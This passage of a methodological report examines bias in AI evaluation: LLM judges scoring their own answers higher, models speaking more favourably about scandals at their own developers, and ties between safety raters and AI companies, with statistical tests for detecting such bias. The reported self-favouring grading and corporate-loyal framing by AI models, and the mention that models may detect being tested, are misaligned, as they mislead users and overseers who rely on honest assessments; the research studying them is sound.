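| Peers' average for the other models | 6.09 | 5.76 |
| Self-preference | +0.83 | +0.11 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored itself only 0.2 points lower than its peers did, but it scored the other models about a full point lower than their peers did. This changed the ranking, putting GPT-5.6 Sol first overall with 8.04, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 7.61, even though both of the other judges ranked Claude first. They gave Claude 8.15 and 8.29, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave it 6.40.

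The peers are not a perfectly neutral baseline, because GPT-5.6 Sol is one of Grok's peers. With only Qwen's scores as the baseline, self-preference is 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.06 for Grok, so GPT-5.6 Sol still favours itself but Grok's small advantage disappears.

The figure of 0.83 may be too low, because the weakest models already scored 3 or 4 out of 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol could not mark them down much further. It scored four stronger models from other companies 1.2 to 1.8 points below the peers' averages. Compared with those four alone, it would favour itself by about 1.3 points and GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, by 1.1 points. The result for Luna is closer to sponsorship bias than self-preference is, because the judge and the model share only a developer. Brueckner and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol recognised Luna as a related model or just disagreed with the other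 judges about its quality.

Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, used a larger grid. Eleven models answered questions about pictures, and all eleven then marked every answer as right or wrong against a reference answer. The researchers calculated what was left of each score after removing the averages:

residual(m,j) = y(m,j) − average for model m − average from judge j + overall average.

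All eleven models had a positive residual for their own answers, which would happen about once in 2,000 times if the signs were random and independent. The residuals averaged 2.6 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 for Ministral-3-8B to 12.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model in the study.

These residuals slightly understate the bias, because a judge's score for itself is also included in the averages the formula subtracts. If the judges scored all other models without bias, an average residual of 2.6 in an 11-by-11 grid would mean a true advantage of 2.6 × 11 ÷ 10, or about 2.9 points. The K-Bench formula avoids this by leaving the judge's own scores out of the peers' averages.

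Differences in strictness were much larger than self-preference. The most lenient judge accepted 72% of all answers and the strictest accepted 40%. These differences affect the ranking if each model grades itself, but not if one judge grades every model. Teja and colleagues therefore took the majority verdict of the eleven judges, which agreed with human graders on 96.0% of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge.

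### Bias or better judgement?

Both formulas treat the other judges' opinion as the truth. But GPT-5.6 Sol may have marked its rivals down because it found real errors that the other judges missed. It was the strictest judge in K-Bench, and the judges disagreed most about scientific accuracy, where a grader has to know the subject. A model that avoids a certain kind of error may also be good at spotting it. No human expert graded the K-Bench results, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-5.6 Sol was biased or more accurate than the other judges.

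When a task has an answer key, it can show whether an AI judge is right to prefer its own answer. If the judge answered a question wrongly and a rival answered it correctly, preferring its own answer is a mistake. That mistake may not be favouritism, since a model that could not solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge to choose again:

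self-preference = probability of choosing its own wrong answer − probability of choosing another model's wrong answer.

On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answers over correct ones 35% of the time, but this was only 6.5 points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers over the same correct ones. Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 34% of the time, 8 points less often than it chose other models'. Across 16 models and nine datasets, the judges' uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

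On a set of open-ended requests, Gemma 2 9B chose its own inferior answers 44% of the time, and 23 percentage points of this remained after the control. These requests had no answer key, so a majority vote of three other AI models determined which answers were inferior. If those models shared a preference that Gemma lacked, some of the 23 points may reflect that difference rather than bias.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, dealt with open-ended tasks by comparing only answers of about equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers, and the researchers paired those whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a 10-point scale. Each model then compared its own answers with their matches in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model picked the same answer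 both times.

The researchers also measured how often each model chose a designated answer from an equally good pair that other models had written. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time and the designated answer 43.4% of the time, a self-preference of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19.3% of the time and the designated answer 42.2% of the time, a self-preference of −0.229. Eight of the 20 models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three had scores close to zero.

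A judge that cannot choose consistently can score near zero without being fair. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.001, but it chose the same answer in both orders less than 1% of the time, whether or not the answer was its own.

The contrast with the grid of eleven models, all of which favoured themselves, may come from the task. A model that misunderstands a question may give a wrong answer and then accept it because of the same misunderstanding. This raises its score for itself even if it in no way favours its own style. Yang and colleagues removed most differences in quality, so style probably mattered more in their test. Their result depends on GPT-5 and Gemini having scored the answers correctly. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers by quality, and their groupings agreed with the AI scores about which pairs were equal in 79.8% of cases, although the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult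 ones.

Human scores can also enter the calculation directly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted "gold" score from the score that a judge gives itself. This is simple, but a judge that is generous to everyone will seem to favour itself. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used a regression that allows for differences in generosity. In simplified form, it is

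J(m,j) = α(j) + β(j)·H(m) + γ(j)·Self(m,j) + λ(j)·Family(m,j) + ε(m,j).

J(m,j) is judge j's score for an answer by model m, and H(m) is the average human score for that answer. The constant α(j) measures how high the judge's scores are in general, and β(j) measures how closely they follow the human scores. Self is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and Family is 1 if another model from the judge's family did. The coefficient γ(j) therefore measures self-preference, and λ(j) measures favour towards other models in the family, which makes it the counterpart of the tie effect.

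Researchers collected human ratings of 5,364 answers by nine models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers, and those of other models in the same family, higher than the human ratings predicted. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted.

Errors in the human scores can look like favouritism. If H(m) is a noisy measure of quality, the regression will underestimate β(j) and attribute some of the effect of a good model's real quality to γ(j) or λ(j). A judge from a company with good models would then seem to favour them even if it graded perfectly. Averaging more human ratings per answer reduces this problem. The problem would be worse for safety ratings, because experts disagree more about whether a company is safe than about whether a summary is accurate.

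### Hiding and swapping names

A judge may still recognise its own work by its writing style after the model's name is removed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by having models select story elements instead of writing. Ten models each chose 20 elements, such as an event or a character, from the same list of 200. They then graded one another's selections from 1 to 7.

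Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models', but most other judges also ranked Kimi's selections near the top. After adjusting for quality and strictness, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.003 points (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). This excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores. Including them raised the average to 0.18 points, but self-preference across all ten judges was not significant in a statistical model that let the effect vary by judge.

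The researchers then labelled selections of similar quality as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 and those labelled as another model's scored about 4.5, whichever model had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own. Compared with unlabelled selections, the "own" label raised scores on average and the "other" label lowered them.

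When texts carry real company names, reputation can also affect a judge's choice. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) describes an experiment that swapped the names on texts by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In one comparison, Claude's texts won 60% of preference votes under their true name but 18% when labelled as Gemini's. Gemini gave 61% of its votes to ChatGPT's texts when they were labelled as Claude's. A judge can therefore be biased towards a name without any tie to the company behind it.

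*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports a test that instead changed which company the judge was told had made it. Models told they came from OpenAI preferred OpenAI to Google and Anthropic, while those told they came from Google preferred Google. The preference followed the identity in the prompt, so it need not have come from anything the developer built into the model. An evaluator could remove at least this influence by not telling an AI judge which company made it.

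### How models discuss their makers' scandals

A safety rater has to weigh evidence about a company rather than compare two answers. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested AI models on a task closer to this. They used 25 prompts to ask 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. AI judges then scored how favourable each response was. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the responses.

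In their regression, the favourability of a response depends on separate constants for the model, the story, the judge and the prompt, plus

θ(c)·Own.

Own is +½ if the story is about company c, which made the model, and −½ if it is about another company, so θ(c) is the full difference between the two cases. The story constants allow for some scandals being milder than others, and the model constants for some models being more positive about everything. A θ of 1 would mean that a company's models were always entirely favourable to it and entirely unfavourable to its rivals.

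| Company | θ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

To check whether chance could explain these effects, Finke and Casper used a permutation test. They fitted the regression without θ, shuffled the unexplained differences between responses a million times, and recalculated θ after each shuffle. Shuffling breaks any link between a response and the company whose scandal it discusses. For xAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic, the real θ was at the extreme edge of the values from the shuffled data, and for OpenAI it was nearly as extreme.

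The effect may arise because a developer trained its models to protect its reputation, or because the training data contained favourable text by its employees. A model may also have more information about its maker, and so better reasons to doubt a story. Adjusting for each model's knowledge cutoff barely changed the results. At each of the four companies with a significant effect, the newest model was the least partial, but newer models may also be better at detecting that they are being tested.

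Models may favour their makers less when making forecasts than when judging scandals. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to estimate the probability that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035, based on a social media post tagged with a company's name. The estimates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 did not change when the company was OpenAI.

These results also matter for human raters, who may ask an AI model to summarise the evidence on the company that made it. Comparing summaries from several companies' models would make any partiality easier to see.

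### The main safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition. Anthropic came first overall and led five of the six categories. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the index, which is published twice a year, found that the whole industry fell short on "existential" threats.

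The institute has old ties to at least two AI developers. Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, led an early funding round for Anthropic in 2021. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, gave the institute $10 million in 2015. The institute's campaigns could also influence its grades, since an organisation that warns the public about AI has some reason to find every company unsafe. This bias would lower all the grades and leave the ranking unchanged.

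SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well developers identify and control the risks of their models. Its own researchers do the grading, so if SaferAI itself has a tie to a company, that tie could affect every score. In the index, by contrast, one expert's tie affects only a seventh of the average if the experts count equally.

Common Sense Media rates products rather than companies. It has rated Claude a lower risk than ChatGPT-5, although Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation both fund its Youth AI Safety Institute.

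AILuminate tests whether models give dangerous answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. Its publisher, MLCommons, is an industry consortium whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. The first version used several AI judges. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that a single evaluator trained by MLCommons has graded the answers since version 1.2. Messing is affiliated with MLCommons.

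Messing had three AI judges grade 141 answers on this benchmark by models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI. Differences in the judges' general strictness accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average score, and disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Only the disagreements about particular answers could contain favouritism towards one company, because a judge's general strictness affects all companies alike. Messing did not break these disagreements down by company, but the same grades could be used to do so.

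### Comparing tied and untied raters

The K-Bench formula works for a panel of human experts if companies take the place of models. Suppose some panel members have a tie to Company A, such as past employment or a research grant. The invented grades below are on a scale from 0 to 4.

| | Company A | Average of other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Experts tied to A | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Other experts | 2.6 | 1.7 |

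The tied experts are slightly more generous to everyone, and both groups think that A is better than its rivals. The tie effect is

(3.1 − 1.9) − (2.6 − 1.7) = 0.3 grade points.

This calculation requires each expert's grade for each company, not just the panel's average, and a list of each expert's ties. The publisher could keep the experts anonymous by listing their grades and ties under codes instead of names, although outsiders might recognise someone with an unusual employment history.

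A panel of seven is also very small. If only one member has a tie to A, that person will be the most generous to A one time in seven even if the tie has no effect. Pooling several editions would help only if the membership or the ties changed, because an expert's opinion of a company will probably persist from one edition to the next.

The experts' ties may also result from their opinions. Someone who thinks Anthropic is unusually careful is more likely to work there or accept its money, and would have graded it generously anyway. Comparing the same expert's grades before and after the tie began would remove this existing difference in opinion. Without that comparison, the estimate measures how much the tied experts' views differ from their colleagues', which is still useful to a publisher choosing a balanced panel.

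### Grading the same evidence under different names

An experiment can separate a company's name from its conduct. A publisher could give raters a file describing a developer's safety tests, incidents and policies, and randomly vary the name on it. The comparison is

τ = (tied raters' score under A's name − their score under B's name) − (untied raters' score under A's name − their score under B's name).

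If raters tied to company A give the same file 70 under A's name and 62 under B's, while untied raters give it 68 and 64, the effect of the tie is (70 − 62) − (68 − 64) = 4 points. Subtracting the untied raters' gap removes the effect of reputation, which was large when researchers swapped the names of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Untied raters may have a good reason to score the file differently under the two names, because a promise to delay a dangerous model deserves more credit from a company that has kept similar promises.

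Different raters should see the two versions, because anyone who read both would notice the swap. The files should describe plausible but invented conduct, since experts would recognise the large developers' real policies even with the names removed. Researchers could measure the effect of recognition by asking raters to guess the company afterwards and checking whether any bias is concentrated among those who guessed correctly.

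The experiment would show how a tie affects the reading of a file, which may differ from its effect on a public rating. Raters who know that their grades will be published may be more careful, or more worried about offending a funder. AI judges are easier to test this way because a researcher can give the same model every version of the file in separate conversations. AILuminate's evaluator is therefore a good candidate if it accepts company names in its input.

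### Grades before and after a tie begins

Common Sense Media launched its institute in May 2026, which allows a before-and-after test like the one for Moody's and its shareholders. An analyst would compare how ratings changed for Anthropic's and OpenAI's products with how they changed for products from companies that did not fund the institute. Common Sense Media had already announced a partnership with OpenAI in January 2024, so the period without a tie ends earlier for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

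Both the products and the funding have changed, and a chatbot that gains parental controls deserves a better rating regardless of who funds the rater. Risk labels are also coarse, so a rater could become noticeably more lenient without moving any product from "high" to "moderate". Outside graders could reduce both problems by marking the original test conversations from both periods without knowing their dates. The analyst could then check whether the published ratings of funded companies' products had become more generous relative to the outside graders' marks.

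### Do the summaries match the findings?

Readers of a safety report often see only its headline grade. In Cochrane's review of medical research, conclusions matched results less often when industry had sponsored the study, and the same comparison is possible for safety ratings. Outside readers would receive the detailed findings without the company's name or the final grade, and say what grade they would expect. The regression is

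G(c,r) = a + b·F(c,r) + τ·T(c,r) + ε(c,r),

where G(c,r) is the grade that rater r published for company c, F(c,r) is the grade the readers expected and T(c,r) is 1 if there is a tie. A positive τ means that tied companies receive better grades than their own reports justify.

The Summer 2026 index shows why such a comparison needs more than one case. Its reviewers ranked Anthropic first but also criticised it for "questionable military engagements", which Krishan presents as a contradiction. Both judgements can be consistent if Anthropic did better than its rivals in the other areas the index covers. If similar military work had lowered another company's grade more, that would be evidence of favouritism.

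This test needs only published reports and some readers. But it can detect bias only in how raters turn findings into grades. If a rater with ties to a company never investigates a problem, the findings will look good and the grade will match them.

### Bak-Coleman's network

All of these tests need some raters without the tie in question. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that such raters are scarce. It examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. In an open letter on how outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, the group said that companies should use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent".

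Bak-Coleman mapped the connections between the forum's members, AI companies and charities. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers to the causes it considers most beneficial. In his account, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities, the charities fund the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of the evaluator Guidelight previously advised OpenAI and worked at a philanthropy and at a research centre with effective altruist funding. A METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce, another forum member.

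Passing a donor's money through a charity before it reaches an evaluator does not necessarily remove the donor's influence. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would react if oil companies' investors funded a charity that funded the inspectors of oil companies. He expects evaluators to reply that donors have given away their shares and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that his point is about the structure, not anyone's actions or intentions, and that the public must also see the evaluators as independent.

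In the evaluators' defence, METR accepts no money from AI companies, and its written test for staff conflicts is whether full disclosure would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them learned at the companies that build those models. Excluding everyone who did would make evaluators more independent but probably less able to find a hidden danger. Donations made through a charity also give a developer less direct control than a contract it can decline to renew.

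Bak-Coleman's map shows that the evaluators have connections through which bias could occur. It contains no grades, so it cannot show whether any connection changed one. It also lacks a comparison with other small, specialised fields, where people often share employers and funders. Its main statistical use is as a source for the tie variable T. An analyst could count the steps between each evaluator and each developer, and test whether grades are more generous when there are fewer steps. Kedia and colleagues found a similar pattern at Moody's, which most favoured the companies in which its own shareholders had the largest stakes.

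The test would fail if every evaluator were equally close to every developer, because the constants for evaluators and companies would absorb any effect of the network. Comparisons within the network could not detect a bias that all its members shared. Differences between ties are therefore more informative than the size of the network. For instance, an evaluator whose main donor holds shares in Anthropic has a different exposure from one whose staff came from OpenAI.

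Ties can also make a rater harsher. A rater whose donors have invested in one developer may mark down its rivals, and a rater who left a company over a safety dispute may mark down that company. Some raters may be strict with a funder to prove their independence. Evaluators who depend on donors worried about human extinction have a reason to emphasise danger at every company, including those the donors have invested in.

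An analyst who expects only leniency will miss these effects, or see no bias when favour and harshness cancel out. The regression can include a separate term for rivals:

G(c,r) = α(c) + κ(r) + τ·T(c,r) + ρ·R(c,r) + ε(c,r).

Here α(c) is the company's constant, κ(r) is the rater's, and R(c,r) is 1 if company c is a close rival of a company that rater r is tied to. A negative ρ means that the rater is harsh on those rivals. The estimate requires some companies that are neither tied to the rater nor close rivals of the tied company. If all the other companies are rivals, a bonus for the tied company looks the same as a penalty for its rivals, as in the invented leaderboard of two models.

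## How large must a bias be before the data can show it?

A public database of AI scores may hold little information about sponsorship bias, even one as large as Reuel and colleagues collected, with about 102,000 results on 5,816 models. This is because only a handful of developers have known ties to any given evaluator or benchmark. Testing 30 OpenAI models on FrontierMath instead of three would measure OpenAI's advantage there more precisely, but the sample would still include only one developer with a tie to the benchmark.

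### Why thousands of scores can count as a few dozen

Models from the same developer often share training data, methods and a base model, so they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models from a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they were 6.6 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 entries on another leaderboard and found that many were modified copies of a few base models. It calls this pseudo-replication, which makes estimates look more precise than they are.

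Benchmarks overlap too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. The model constants in the regression for β remove this factor, but they don't remove Claude's particular strength in software engineering. Epoch AI found that strength in most generations of Claude. Five coding benchmarks with ties to Anthropic would therefore all show much the same excess.

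Clustering means that observations fall into groups whose members share part of their error. It increases the variance of an average by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ.

Here k is the number of observations in each group. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the error variance that members of a group have in common.

Suppose an analyst has 200 matched pairs of scores, 25 from each of eight developers, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 4 points. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of the average gap would be 4 ÷ √200 = 0.28 points. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2, and the standard error becomes

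0.28 × √8.2 = 0.81 points.

The 200 pairs then carry about as much information as 24 independent ones. An average gap of 1 point would be highly significant with the first standard error but not significant with the second.

Questions and repeated runs also form clusters. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found a standard error of 0.44 points for a model's score when he ignored the shared passages and 1.34 when he accounted for them. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding benchmark. With correlations that high, running a model ten times on one task gives no more information than running it once on one or two independent tasks.

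Sometimes every score shares an error, for example because the same AI judge graded them all with the same prompt. Messing found that standard errors that ignored choices such as the judge and prompt were 53% to 70% too small in his tests of safety and political ideology. More data can make this problem worse because it narrows the confidence interval without correcting the shared error. In his simulation with Arena battles, 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the true value only 78% of the time once there were 2,000 battles.

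Standard software can allow for clustering, but the usual method fails when very few developers have a tie. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated data with one treated unit, 100 untreated units and no treatment effect. A test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 84% of the time. With five treated units the rate was still 15%. A regression fits a single treated unit perfectly, so the software calculates that unit's error as zero, and adding more untreated units does not fix this.

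### A permutation test with eight developers

A permutation test doesn't need an estimate of that error. The analyst moves the tie to each developer in turn, recalculates the tie effect, and counts how often the result is at least as large as the real one. In the version that *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) describes as more popular, the p-value is

p = (assignments with an effect at least as large as the real one, including the real one) ÷ (all possible assignments).

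In this invented example, Developer A has a tie to Benchmark 1 and Developer B has a tie to Benchmark 2. Each number is how far, in points, a developer's models scored on average above or below the scores predicted from their results on other tests.

| Developer | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 (tied) | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 (tied) |
| C | 1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 |
| F | −1 | −1 |
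| G | −3 | −2 |
| H | −4 | −3 |

Each developer contributes one number per benchmark, however many models it has, so similarities between its models can't make the result look more certain.

On Benchmark 1, A's excess is the highest of the eight, so p = 1/8, or 0.125. The p-value would be the same if A's excess were 50 points instead of 5. One benchmark with one tied developer out of eight can therefore never reach the usual 5% threshold. Reaching it would take at least 20 developers.

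Two benchmarks are enough to reach the significance threshold. The tied developers' excesses add up to 5 + 4 = 9. If each tie could have fallen on any of the eight developers, there are 8 × 8 = 64 possible assignments, and only the real one gives a total as high as 9, so the p-value is 1/64, or about 0.016. If B and D had swapped scores on Benchmark 2, the real total would be 7, one other assignment would give a higher total, and the p-value would be 2/64, or about 0.03.

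This calculation is valid only if the two ties are independent. If a single developer had funded both benchmarks, only eight assignments would be possible and the smallest p-value would again be 1/8.

The test also assumes that every developer was equally likely to get the tie, which is doubtful because developers choose what to fund. *Cluster-Robust Inference* warns that permutation tests are not exact when treatment was not random. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that these tests do not require groups to have similar errors, but they need stronger assumptions about who received the treatment.

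With more tied developers, the analyst can leave the ties in place and reverse the signs of the estimated effects. This method assumes that errors are as likely to be positive as negative. If six tied developers all show a positive effect, only two of the 64 possible sign patterns (all positive and all negative) give an average as far from zero, so p = 2/64, or 0.03. With five developers the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, so Alvarez and colleagues give six tied developers as the minimum for a test at the 5% level.

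An evaluator can satisfy the assumption of random assignment by randomizing something itself. Epoch AI withheld 20 of the 48 unpublished problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 from OpenAI. If it had chosen those 20 at random, a permutation test could have given a very small p-value from this one developer's results, because there are more than 16 trillion ways to choose 20 problems from 48. That test would measure only the effect of access to the problems on OpenAI's results.

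### The smallest bias a dataset can reveal

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true bias that a dataset would reveal with a stated probability, usually 80%. For a test at the 5% level on the average of n independent gaps, the required number of pairs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ δ²,

where s is the standard deviation of the gaps and δ is the bias to be detected. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% probability. If s is 4 points, detecting an average gap of 1 point takes

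2.8² × 4² ÷ 1² ≈ 125 pairs.

The number of pairs needed to detect a bias is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a gap of half a point would take about 500 pairs and a gap of 2 points about 31.

A standard deviation of 4 points is between the 1 point in Epoch's seven GPQA Diamond gaps and the roughly 11 points in SPAR's 194 pairs. With a standard deviation of 11 points, detecting a 1-point gap would take about 950 pairs. Messing's results suggest that 4 may be slightly too low for tests of agents. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work in a command line, he estimated that the choice of scaffold shifts models' scores relative to one another with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If the developer and the outsider use different scaffolds, this alone gives the gap a standard deviation of 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points.

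A tie effect takes more data to measure than over-reporting because it is a difference between two averages. With the same 4-point standard deviation, detecting a tie effect of 1 point would take about 250 pairs from tied developers and 250 from others.

Clustering multiplies all these numbers by the design effect. The table shows the smallest detectable average gap with eight developers and a standard deviation of 4 points.

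| Pairs per developer | Total pairs | If all pairs are independent (points) | If ρ = 0.3 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 128 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 800 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

The last column hardly improves because each new model repeats most of what its developer's other models have already shown. With G developers, the minimum detectable effect can't fall below

2.8 × s × √(ρ ÷ G) = 2.8 × 4 × √(0.3 ÷ 8) = 2.2 points,

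however many models the analyst adds. (The true limit is somewhat higher, because the multiplier 2.8 assumes a large sample.) With 16 pairs per developer, detecting a 1-point gap would take about 690 pairs from 43 developers. Reuel and colleagues found only 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both the developer and a third party had reported.

The number of questions also limits how small a difference a comparison within one benchmark can detect. Under plausible assumptions, Miller calculates that a benchmark with 198 questions, the length of GPQA Diamond, can reliably detect a difference between two models only if it is at least 13.2 points. Running each model ten times lowers the minimum to 7.5 points. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 1,000 questions, even without any randomness in the models' answers.

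### Placebo ties and control benchmarks

Even in a study large enough to detect bias, a confounder can look like the effect of a tie. One check is to repeat the analysis with placebo ties, which the analyst assigns to developers that have none. For example, the analyst could pretend that Google had funded FrontierMath. About 5% of placebo ties should appear significant at the 5% level. If 30% do, the standard errors are too small or the analysis has missed a confounder. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (2018) turns this check into a formal test by assigning placebo treatments to every possible combination of groups.

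Placebo ties can also show which confounder is responsible. A placebo tie between Anthropic and a coding benchmark would probably have a positive effect, showing that coding skill can be mistaken for favouritism.

Undisclosed ties weaken the placebo check. Before OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public, an analyst who used OpenAI as a placebo might have found a real bias and wrongly concluded that the method was faulty.

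Control benchmarks are tests that no developer could have influenced, such as a new mathematics exam written after the models' release by people with no ties to developers. The analyst runs the same regression on the exam, treating it as the tied benchmark. If the tied developer's models beat their predicted scores by 4 points on the tied benchmark and by 3 on the exam, at most 1 point can be attributed to the tie.

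Keeping a benchmark's questions private is not enough to make it a control. Artificial Analysis (2026) says that 60% of the latest version of its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score, uses private test sets or held-out answers. This makes it harder for developers to train on the questions. But one of the private tests, FrontierCode 2.0, comes from Cognition, a company that sells AI coding agents. Cognition's commercial interests could influence the choice of tasks. An analyst choosing controls therefore needs to know who wrote, funded and saw each test.

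### Testing many ties without finding false ones

An analyst who tested 40 ties that had no effect would still expect two significant results at the 5% level. Holm's procedure limits the probability of even one false finding. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of findings that are false. Each compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with a series of limits. Here are the limits for five tests with invented p-values:

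| p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without correction, four results would be significant. Holm's procedure leaves two, because it stops at the first p-value above its limit. Benjamini-Hochberg leaves three, because it finds the largest p-value within its limit and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. *evalci* (2026), a free software package for comparing language models, applies either procedure to every comparison between models, not just those a user might choose to report.

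Correcting for multiple tests makes bias much harder to detect when few developers have ties. With two tied benchmarks and eight developers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/64, or 0.0156. Holm's correction requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.0167 with three tests, but at most 0.0125 with four, so an analyst who runs four or more such tests can't get a significant result from any of them, however large the bias.

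The correction also works only if the analyst counts every test. An analyst who tries three definitions of a tie, four sets of benchmarks and two ways of adjusting for ability has run 24 analyses, even if the final paper contains one. Analysts can avoid uncounted tests by specifying the ties, the benchmarks, the regression and the correction before anyone sees the results. Finke and Casper did this for their study of how models discuss their makers' scandals.

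Preregistered plans seem to be rare for benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for a link to one, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks, though some plans may exist without a link. A plan gives little protection if the analyst has already seen the scores, so the best time to register one is before a new group of models comes out.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

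No analyst can control for everything that differs between developers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models and found that some developers systematically get better performance than others from the same amount of computing. If such an advantage is concentrated in one skill, the model constants will not remove it. Instead of claiming to have removed all such differences, an analyst can calculate how large a hidden one would have to be to explain the result. For a single confounder,

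false tie effect = g × d,

where g is the number of points that one unit of the confounder adds to a score on the tied benchmark, relative to other benchmarks, and d is how many more units the tied developers have. Suppose the estimated tie effect is 4 points, and a unit is one standard deviation of some unmeasured kind of maths training that adds 3 points. The tied developers would need 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.3 standard deviations more of this training than their rivals to explain the whole effect.

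Readers can use the strength of a known confounder to judge whether a hidden one could plausibly explain an estimated effect. In the invented grid of two maths benchmarks and one coding benchmark, comparing only the maths benchmarks cut the estimated tie effect from 9 points to 4, so differences in skill accounted for 5 points. A hidden confounder 80% as strong would explain the other 4, so they would be weak evidence of bias.

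The same approach works for the permutation test, which assumes that every developer was equally likely to get the tie. Suppose that in both cases the tied developer was in fact twice as likely to get it as each of the other seven. Its probability was then 2/9 instead of 1/8, and the p-value for the two benchmarks rises from 0.016 to

(2/9)² = 0.049.

If the tied developers were any more likely than that to get the ties, the result would no longer be significant at the 5% level. A developer with a special interest in maths could easily be twice as likely as its rivals to fund a maths benchmark, so two cases would not be convincing without other evidence.

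### Showing that a bias is small

A study that finds no significant bias may simply have been too small to detect one, unlike DellaVigna and Hermle's study of film critics. Equivalence testing can show that a bias is smaller than a stated margin. The analyst tests whether the data rule out a bias above the margin, and also whether they rule out a bias equally large in the other direction. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. With a margin of 1 point, the possible results are:

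| 90% confidence interval (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.4 to 0.6 | No bias found, and any bias is smaller than the margin |
| −1.5 to 2.5 | No bias found, but there could be one larger than the margin |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | A bias exists, but it is smaller than the margin |
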